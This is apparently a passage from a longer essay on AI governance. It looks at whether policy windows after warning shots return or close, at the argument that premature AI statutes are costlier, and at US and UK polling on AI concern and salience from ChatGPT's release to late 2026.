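*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, replies that governments may not need a disaster before they act. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and unusually fast since the start of 2026. Job losses or smaller incidents might be enough, and politicians have a personal reason to act because the worst outcomes would kill them too. The author compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before seeing one detonated. But shared fear can put a danger on the agenda without producing an agreement. As the post acknowledges, the United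 States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament after the Second World War but could not agree on the details.

Events in 2026 point the same way. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic largely prompted Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill. But Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found that House leaders planned no action before the election.

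### When the response is badly aimed

A policy window can also lead to the wrong policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks gave little reason for this. Emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration controls. The FBI and the CIA, which had more power to prevent attacks, stayed outside the new department. FEMA was politically weaker and could not avoid being moved.

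The reorganisation drew attention and money towards terrorism and away from natural hazards, and FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of the department. Birkland accepts that FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks and that Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger agency in 2005, but he thinks the reforms significantly damaged the country's ability to handle natural disasters. The officials designing the new system largely ignored decades of social science research on how people respond to such disasters. This complicates his earlier finding about policy communities, because having expertise ready is of limited use if the people in charge consult someone else.

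In 2006 Congress returned the preparedness functions to FEMA. It took a catastrophe to open this second window, which allowed lawmakers to correct part of a mistake made in the first.

AI accidents could also lead governments to speed up. Another post titled *Warning shots* describes how, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans wanted more technology of their own. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959.

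*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect something similar in an AI race. In its model, a disaster harms a developer by the same amount, D, whether the developer or its rival causes it. If each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster by going first, the expected loss is 0.2D either way, so a warning shot that makes D look larger gives neither developer a reason to hold back. If a developer thinks its own risk is only 10 per cent and its rival's is 20, letting the rival go first adds 0.1D to its expected loss, so the worse a disaster looks, the more that developer wants to win. The paper concludes that a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

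Both Sputnik and the model concern events that reach governments before they have a plan for restraint. *Preparing for a warning shot* draws the hopeful conclusion that people who prepare may have a lot of influence over the response, since it could go either way. A Lawfare article that treats Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning shot recommends that the US government hire more technical staff and standardise its evaluations of open-source models. Otherwise, it argues, a later jump in capabilities might leave officials to choose between a crackdown and simply accepting the new model's role in society. These replies are sensible, but they are arguments for preparing in advance, which an organisation cannot do if it waits for the accident before getting involved.

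### How many windows a fast takeoff leaves

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, and a fast one might take months. If windows for AI law opened at random, on average once every two years, a country could expect five during a ten-year takeoff, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99 per cent. That chance would fall to 63 per cent for a two-year takeoff and 8 per cent for a two-month one.

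Whether another window opens therefore depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts, which nobody knows. If the two-month takeoff has a 20 per cent chance and the ten-year one an 80 per cent chance, the chance of no further window is 19 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the fast case, so a better estimate for the slow case would hardly change it.

Windows might instead follow advances in AI. A fast takeoff would then bring them closer together without reducing their number. If five advances were spread over ten years, legislators would have about two years to respond to each, but if they were spread over ten months, legislators would have about two months. Legislatures can sometimes work that fast. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, but the Act included many surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. A fast takeoff would likewise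 favour proposals that already existed.

Some windows may also open too late to help. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* observes that people could pass a point of no return without noticing, and that any useful warning has to come before it. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments act conservatively for the same reason. Better monitoring would give policymakers more notice, though it could not lengthen a takeoff that lasted two months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that developers are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers.

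Shulman's view of the risk changed as he came to expect less time to prepare. In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more* (2023), he recalls that in the 2000s he might have put the risk of a forcible AI takeover at 10 per cent, partly because he expected to have much more time to build movements and prepare. He thinks political will may arrive late, but he does not suggest that preparation can wait until then.

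### Whether a latecomer can use the next window

When a policy window reopens, some of the organisations that support the policy may not be ready to use it. The foundation described earlier needed 32 months to become effective after the event that prompted it to move. With ten years left and a window every two years on average, it would be ready for between three and four of the expected five. With two years left, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one window, but the foundation would not be ready in time to use it.

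To use a returning window, an organisation has to start before the next event. A group that missed the debate after ChatGPT's release could still be early for a later one if it began hiring soon afterwards, but a group that waits for each accident before hiring will be late every time. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence, likewise argues that people who want to use a warning shot must prepare now.

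Defeated campaigners may also have an advantage over newcomers. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) proposes that policymakers learn from disasters by accumulating experience from earlier ones, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of its author, Thomas A. Birkland. Advocates probably learn in a similar way. Those who lost the fight over SB 1047 know which clauses drew the most opposition and which legislators wavered. A newcomer can hire some of them, but will have to compete for them with everyone else the same event has brought into the field.

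Some latecomers do very well. After September 11, defence and security contractors presented their existing work as homeland security and, as Birkland describes, helped to shape the new system. They already had products, staff and government customers. A cybersecurity firm or an association of auditors might enter AI policy as quickly, while a new advocacy group would first have to build relationships with government. The contractors' success also shows that a wider window lets in more competitors, some of whom want money for technology and have little interest in restraining it.

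## The view that regulating too early is the costlier mistake

Some people worry more about legislators passing AI laws before they understand what they are regulating than about legislators failing to pass them. If early rules last as long as Pierson's theory suggests, so will the mistakes in them. On this view, a group that turned to AI governance after a badly designed bill had failed may have missed very little and may still be able to help write a better one.

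### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument usually starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

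Waiting for better research does not solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as companies turn it into products, sell them widely and make them part of the economy. This process therefore produces much of the evidence while also making the technology hard to control.

Both sides of the argument about AI cite Collingridge. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the dilemma to argue for acting early, because AI systems in critical infrastructure may do significant harm before anyone recognises it. An article in The Dispatch instead argues from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law, that the best response to a widening gap is often to wait and see where problems arise. For Chesterman (2023), the real question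 with new technologies is when to regulate them, not whether to.

People who want to regulate AI soon fear that the technology will become entrenched, while people who want to wait have the same worry about the law. A Lawfare article calls statutes "sticky", for reasons much like Pierson's. Legislatures can repeal bad statutes, but most have little time to do so.

Collingridge thought decision-makers could manage the dilemma. His advice, which applies to laws as well as technologies, was to rely less on forecasts and to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong.

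### When waiting pays

The Dispatch compares waiting to what finance calls a real option, the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. The option is valuable if the investor expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a legislature has a 60 per cent chance of having picked the right rule for AI. The right rule is worth 100, and the wrong one does 100 worth of harm because nobody repeals it. Acting now is worth 20 on average (60 minus 40). If the legislature waits until it can tell whether the rule is right, it avoids the loss, but by then it may no longer be willing to act. Waiting is worth 60 times the chance that it will still act, so it is better to wait if that chance is above one in three. If AI does 10 worth of harm while the legislature waits, the chance has to be above one in two.

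Now suppose the legislature can repair a wrong rule fairly soon, so the loss from a mistake is only 25. Acting now is then worth 50, and waiting is better only if the chance of acting later is above five in six, even if no harm occurs in the meantime. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when policy windows are likely to return and early mistakes are hard to fix.

### Dean Ball's case against premature statutes

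Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has made this case more fully than most. He was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He takes AI's power seriously, and in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent. He objects to regulating early because he thinks nobody yet knows what sort of thing governments will have to govern.

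He gave the example of AI that can learn new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by letting a model hold far more text in its working memory, and the rules would then need little change. Or they might build a model that rewrites its own parameters as it learns. A regulator would learn much less from a safety test of such a model before release, because the model would keep changing afterwards. A law written for one design could be badly wrong for the other.

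Ball also worries that a few AI companies could become so rich that they overwhelm everyone else, and he thinks freely available, open-source models might prevent this. Strict rules could destroy that safeguard. He admitted that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, but he sees that as a further reason to avoid large commitments now. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the danger as focusing on the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power.

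Ball also expects other interests to take over any powerful regulator. Once AI threatens the jobs of teachers or therapists, their organisations will use whatever public powers they can find. A board created to prevent catastrophes could end up protecting professions from competition, leaving it less time for its original purpose. He sees an early sign of such pressure in Nevada and Illinois laws that stop chatbots from providing mental health services.

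He makes exceptions where the problem is well defined. Mathematicians had good reason to expect that quantum computers would break existing encryption, so governments were right to develop replacements in advance. He thinks defences against biological and cyber attacks deserve similar treatment. But he doesn't think being 60 or 70 per cent sure of a picture of the future is enough to justify imposing broader rules on millions of people.

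Wiblin objected that AI will keep changing, so no calm moment for legislation will arrive, and that officials might learn more from running an imperfect scheme and revising it each year. Ball thinks governments are bad at making such revisions. He also pointed out that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because even if such an event had a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, 19 years out of 20 would pass without one.

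### How positions had changed by 2026

Ball's views have changed with the evidence. He began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024, and his opposition softened as its sponsors amended it, though he still moderately opposed the final version. About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that some serious risks were much closer than he had thought. Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, still attacked a wave of state bills on the use of AI. But later that year he supported SB 53, which California passed about a year after o1-preview's release.

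In June 2026, OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team, as Dina reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from the same month, describes him as pleased that California, New York and Illinois were converging on similar transparency rules. Readers who quote his 2026 essay on Hyperdimensional say he still opposed pauses and bans. In September, Lehane, who runs a separate team at OpenAI, asked Congress for mandatory rules that depend on what models can do and can evolve with the technology.

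By then the federal government was acting without a new statute. An executive order in June asked companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. The June programme alarmed Ball because its details would be classified and intelligence agencies would mostly run it. He feared that officials might test models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose.

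One problem with waiting is that if Congress doesn't act, the president can improvise rules, and these may be more secretive than a statute would have been. The rules would then come before the public debate about them.

### Resilience, and the fear of wasting support

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a very different forecast. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect people and institutions to adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it, which would leave governments time to respond. They want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, for example by funding research on risks and collecting reports of incidents.

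For the risks that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could make society less resilient, since one failure or theft would then matter more. Their argument is weakest for AI that does AI research, because a laboratory can use such a system as soon as it is ready, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals or courts to adopt it.

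Some people who want strong AI laws also fear passing laws too early. Shulman's worry about using up political will too soon applies to weak laws as well as pauses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. A misdirected law may be worse than a weak one, because sponsors of the next bill will also have to defend the earlier law.

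Events so far give this fear only limited support. After California and New York passed transparency laws, Illinois took up similar provisions in SB 315, and Lehane reported that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress. Modest laws evidently did not end demand for further legislation. But AI capabilities also jumped in 2026, and demand might have grown faster without modest laws for legislators to point to.

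### Laws designed to change

Several proposals try to follow Collingridge's advice by making early decisions easier to correct. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described one in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, it will delay the model until specified protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model against theft.

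People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks the dangerous capability will never arrive expects it to require almost nothing. A legislature could also use today's window to pass duties that take effect only later, which should provoke less opposition than immediate ones. But somebody has to choose the tests and decide what a borderline result means, and a company can rewrite a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Ball adds that developers will increasingly make their most important decisions about systems they use internally, before any release. A commitment that applies only at release would not cover those decisions.

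Transparency-first laws require less of developers. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as emphasising transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risks. Ball's draft federal bill, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require leading developers to publish how they evaluate and reduce such risks. It would also require companies behind widely used chatbots to publish how they intend their models to behave. Most leading developers already write documents of this kind, so the added burden is small, and legislators would have better information for a later law. But transparency-first laws don't specify how much safety is enough, so a developer can comply with even a poor plan, as Brundage complained.

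A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Ball's bill would bar new state laws on AI developers in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and mental health, and lift the bar after three years. Its transparency duties would be permanent. An expiry date creates a scheduled policy window, which suits people who come to the issue late. It also makes a neglected rule lapse, whereas the narrowly passed measures that Freitas-Groff studied survived largely because nobody returned to them.

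An expiry date does not settle what should happen after it, and legislators often renew expiring laws. Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date and later made fourteen of them permanent. The effect also depends on which part of a law expires. A safety agency with a sunset clause survives only if legislators keep voting to renew it. Under Ball's bill, the bar on state laws would expire, so the companies that benefit from it would have to win the next vote to keep it.

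Lawmakers can also let a regulator update a threshold, as the EU AI Act does by allowing the European Commission to change its compute threshold without a new law. Samuel Hammond, an economist and former colleague of Ball's, defends compute thresholds in *Ninety-five theses on AI* as a simple, temporary way to identify the leading laboratories for testing and disclosure. Ball expects compute thresholds to become outdated and prefers a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research. That would cover Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but does not plan to release any product before it reaches superintelligence.

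A compute threshold that regulators can update is of limited use until lawmakers say what it is for. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. To keep covering models with that capability, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. But a regulator who wants to cover only the few leading companies might have to raise it, because everyone is training larger models. Both could say they were keeping the law up to date, and lobbyists would try to influence which approach was chosen.

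Broad wording is not an easy substitute. The Lawfare article notes that American copyright law protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and that courts have still struggled to apply it to AI. Ball would leave more to supervisors. He suggests that government license several private bodies to inspect AI developers, and that it check those bodies' work. Like American bank supervisors, the inspectors could warn a company about a practice that broke no rule and return six months later to see what had changed. Ball based this on an academic proposal that he was only 65 to 70 per cent happy with.

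All of these designs need officials who can judge a test result or notice when a threshold is out of date. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for giving policymakers the resources to act early and expand their response as conditions change. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Those who favor acting early and those who favor waiting largely agree on the need for this capacity, and a group that turns to AI governance late can still fund training and technical staff.

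### Where the views part

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, such as how fast attention fades. If it fades within a year or so of each shock, most newcomers will miss the window, as those who fear closing windows say. But new AI systems may keep renewing attention. The speed also matters to people who fear premature law, because a bad statute is most likely to survive when legislators have stopped thinking about it.

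The EU's delays to parts of its own AI Act suggest that important terms can stay open even after a law is enacted. If changes are common late in a bill's passage or after it becomes law, latecomers lose less than they fear and early mistakes do less damage, which weakens two of the three views.

If policy windows close quickly, a failed bill may be the last good chance for years. Shulman, however, would expect a better chance as the danger becomes clearer. Ball thinks the defeat of SB 1047 did some good, because the bill that followed was much less controversial.

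The views differ most on whether organised opposition grows faster than support. If companies gain lobbyists and allies faster than the public becomes concerned, each year of delay makes a strong law harder to pass, but waiting does less harm if concern grows faster. Ball expects many professions to demand protection from AI, so legislators may eventually become very willing to regulate it, though for reasons largely unrelated to preventing catastrophes.

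## Public and political attention to AI from ChatGPT to late 2026

Four years of polls and political events make it possible to check how fast attention to AI fades, but the answer depends on whether attention means concern or salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about AI. Salience is how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, such as prices or health care. Concern can stay high for years while salience stays low, and a legislator can usually ignore a worry that voters mention only when asked without much political risk.

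### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but most of the political reaction came the following spring. On 22 March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Two weeks later Altman and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

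Governments responded in the autumn of 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed with the European Union on a declaration about the risks of the most capable models.

The Bletchley summit reflected the concerns of British ministers in 2023 more than those of voters. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that, in the week of the summit, 18 per cent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50 per cent thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had hardly changed since earlier in the year, despite months of headlines about extinction.

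### The turn towards competitiveness

Safety was still a main subject at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but the hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen AI companies promised there to publish plans for handling severe risks. By the time of Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, governments were competing to attract investment. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

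Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at an apparently much lower cost, which made the race with China seem closer. In May, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models, although he had suggested a similar requirement two years earlier.

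Legislatures remained interested in AI, however. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023. US states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before. Many of the state laws dealt with narrower matters such as deepfakes, and a politician who mentions AI may want to subsidise it, so interest in catastrophic risk could have declined while these counts rose. A group that offered help with election deepfakes in 2024 would have found plenty of willing legislators, but one that wanted to require licences for the most powerful models would have found fewer than in 2023.

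### Concern rose in 2023 and mostly stayed

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides the longest series of comparable survey answers. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

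| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Pew's 2022 survey took place in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so nearly all of the 14-point rise came in the first eight months of public experience with chatbots. Concern has since stayed within two points of the level it reached then. The latest wave surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so these small movements may be sampling error.

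Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults, who had been the least worried group by a clear margin, are now about as worried as pensioners. An advocate who used the 2023 breakdown to choose an audience would therefore target the wrong age groups.

Poll results on catastrophe were less steady. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. Later that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. When YouGov (2023) repeated the AI question on 20 November, after Bletchley, the total was 43 per cent. The three-point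 difference could be mostly sampling error, since the second survey had under 2,000 respondents.

A year later, concern had clearly fallen. MarketingProfs reports that 36 per cent were concerned in a YouGov survey from late November and early December 2024. But YouGov (2025) found in June 2025 that concern about extinction had risen since March, as had the share who expected AI to affect society badly.

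A Gallup series made with Bentley University shows a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, but remained higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Public fear of extinction reached its lowest recorded level just before governments turned away from safety at the Paris summit, and it was already rising four months later. That was well over a year before the resignations and warnings of autumn 2026. Lower public concern may partly explain why governments lost interest, but their loss of interest did not stop concern from rising.

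Worry about jobs has grown more steadily. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a larger rise on a similar question, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. People are less pessimistic about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 per cent of workers worried technology could make their job obsolete, though this was up seven points from a year earlier. Workers who expect to lose their own jobs have a stronger reason to vote on the issue than those who expect other people to lose theirs.

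### Few people rank AI among their main problems

Most months, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Interviewers do not suggest answers, so a problem is counted only if respondents think of it themselves. They can name more than one.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which no more than 1 per cent of respondents named in any month from March to September 2026. Earlier tables show no higher figure back to December 2025 (Gallup, 2026). In September, 30 per cent of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent inflation and 10 per cent immigration. Interviewing for that survey began a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so it captured at most part of the reaction.

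These figures probably understate AI's importance slightly, because Gallup may count an answer about robots taking jobs under unemployment. Congress often legislates on issues that few people name. In September, only 3 per cent named health care and 1 per cent named the environment. A low score means that voters are unlikely to force a bill through a reluctant Congress, but legislators can still pass one that they want for other reasons.

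Polls closer to the November 2026 midterm elections used different questions and still found that AI ranked well below the top issues. In Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and that the share naming it had just reached a new high.

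Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) comes close to measuring the national mood in Kingdon's sense. Senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. The survey dates from the spring, so it shows what Congress believed before the autumn's events. The staff seem to have judged voters' priorities about right.

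People may give AI a low priority because the danger feels more remote than the benefits. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53 per cent of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Opposition is stronger where people face a specific decision. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Town councils may therefore face more pressure over data centre permits than senators face over AI safety bills.

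### The return of attention in 2026

AI company employees began the most recent rise in political attention. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it came largely from people whose employers would have to slow down.

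Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. A few days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all covered the warning, and Senate talks on a safety bill followed.

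By 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. The gap between that 73 per cent and YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023 does not measure a rise in concern, because YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and a system that might "potentially threaten" survival is easier to worry about.

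Where September polls can be compared with earlier ones, the change is often small. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In May, four months before Coxon resigned, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a share of 64 per cent in a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Different pollsters get different results, so the lower figure is not evidence of a fall, but it gives no sign of a sudden jump either.

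Other polls did find a change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry in a survey from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in Britain after the same week of warnings. Most likely, the resignation added somewhat to worry that was already high and gave journalists and politicians a reason to act on it. In Kingdon's terms, it worked as a focusing event mainly because it confirmed a fear people already had.

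The public also wanted more than disclosure. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. On the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These answers are weak evidence of how much people cared about the issue, since a poll does not make them choose between a safety law and a tax cut. But they do suggest that the public would be unlikely to punish a legislator who voted for a strict bill.

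President Trump's position shifted back and forth as attention to AI grew. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters reported, he told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Only 31 per cent of Americans approved of his handling of AI, according to Labow. Public attention seems to have put AI risk on the president's agenda without leading him to support a law, so by late November there was an agenda window in Washington but no clear decision window.

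Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill. That sequence probably delays any domestic law, but the G20 presidency creates a scheduled policy window that newcomers can prepare for. The proposal also returns to much of the Bletchley agenda, three years later and under a different governing party.

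### How long the first period of attention lasted

The first period of high attention has no obvious beginning or end, so any estimate of its length depends on how it is defined. The three definitions below use dates that anyone could have recorded at the time.

| What had to stay high | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| International leaders' interest in safety | Pause letter, March 2023 | Seoul summit, May 2024, or Paris summit, February 2025 | 14 to 23 months |
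| Americans' concern about extinction, above 40 per cent | YouGov survey, April 2023 | Some time between the surveys of November 2023 and November 2024 | 7½ to 20 months |
| White House support for safety rules | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Trump's inauguration, January 2025 | 15 months |

The range for international leaders depends on whether the period ended with the last summit that focused on safety or the first that did not. The range for public concern is wide because no survey with the same question is available for the year in between. Concern may also have passed 40 per cent before YouGov first asked about it. By Pew's broader measure, the period that began in 2023 had not ended by June 2026.

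One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of how long political attention lasted. That is shorter than the 32 months the foundation in the earlier example needed to become effective. If it had started when ChatGPT was released, it would have been ready at the end of July 2025, more than five months after the Paris summit. Anyone who thinks newcomers usually miss the window could cite this as a typical case.

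The same foundation would then have been ready thirteen months before Coxon resigned. It would have missed the first period of attention but been early for the next, provided its board had not cut the programme in between. A foundation that started only when Coxon resigned would be ready in May 2029. The present period will be over by then if it lasts as long as the first did under any of these definitions.

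### One window, a cycle or a rising trend

AI governance had more than one policy window in this period. Nineteen months after the Paris summit, heads of government were again discussing how to keep AI under control, and some were proposing more than they had in 2023. Some opportunities did close for good, such as the chance to build on Biden's executive order while he was in office. But anyone who concluded in early 2025 that the public argument was over would have been wrong within two years.

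Downs's cycle fits the political events better than it fits public opinion. Politicians were alarmed in 2023, lost interest in 2024 and 2025, and then regained it. By the end of 2024, nobody had asked Americans to give up anything substantial for AI safety, so the sacrifices a solution would require can hardly have put them off. It seems more likely that fear of extinction fell because people had used chatbots for two years and nothing terrible had happened. This calm can end quickly when AI systems become more capable, and they advanced greatly in 2026.

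The evidence for a rising trend comes from concern about jobs and from the views of young adults and the political left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The increase since the first peak seems to have come mainly from people on the left, who were slightly less worried than conservatives in 2023. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

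If that gap keeps growing, the next policy window may depend more on which party wins elections than on how worried the public is. But neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51 per cent said they agreed with neither party's AI policies. A politician of either party could still gain from taking up the issue, and similar shares of both parties' supporters want the government to prioritise human control of AI.

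AI might also become important to voters much faster than these polls imply. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American magazine, a pollster worried that only a crisis would make AI a major issue for voters. Another recalled that polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling was overturned. Polls taken before an event are a poor guide to how people will vote after it, particularly when most people already dislike what the event confirms.

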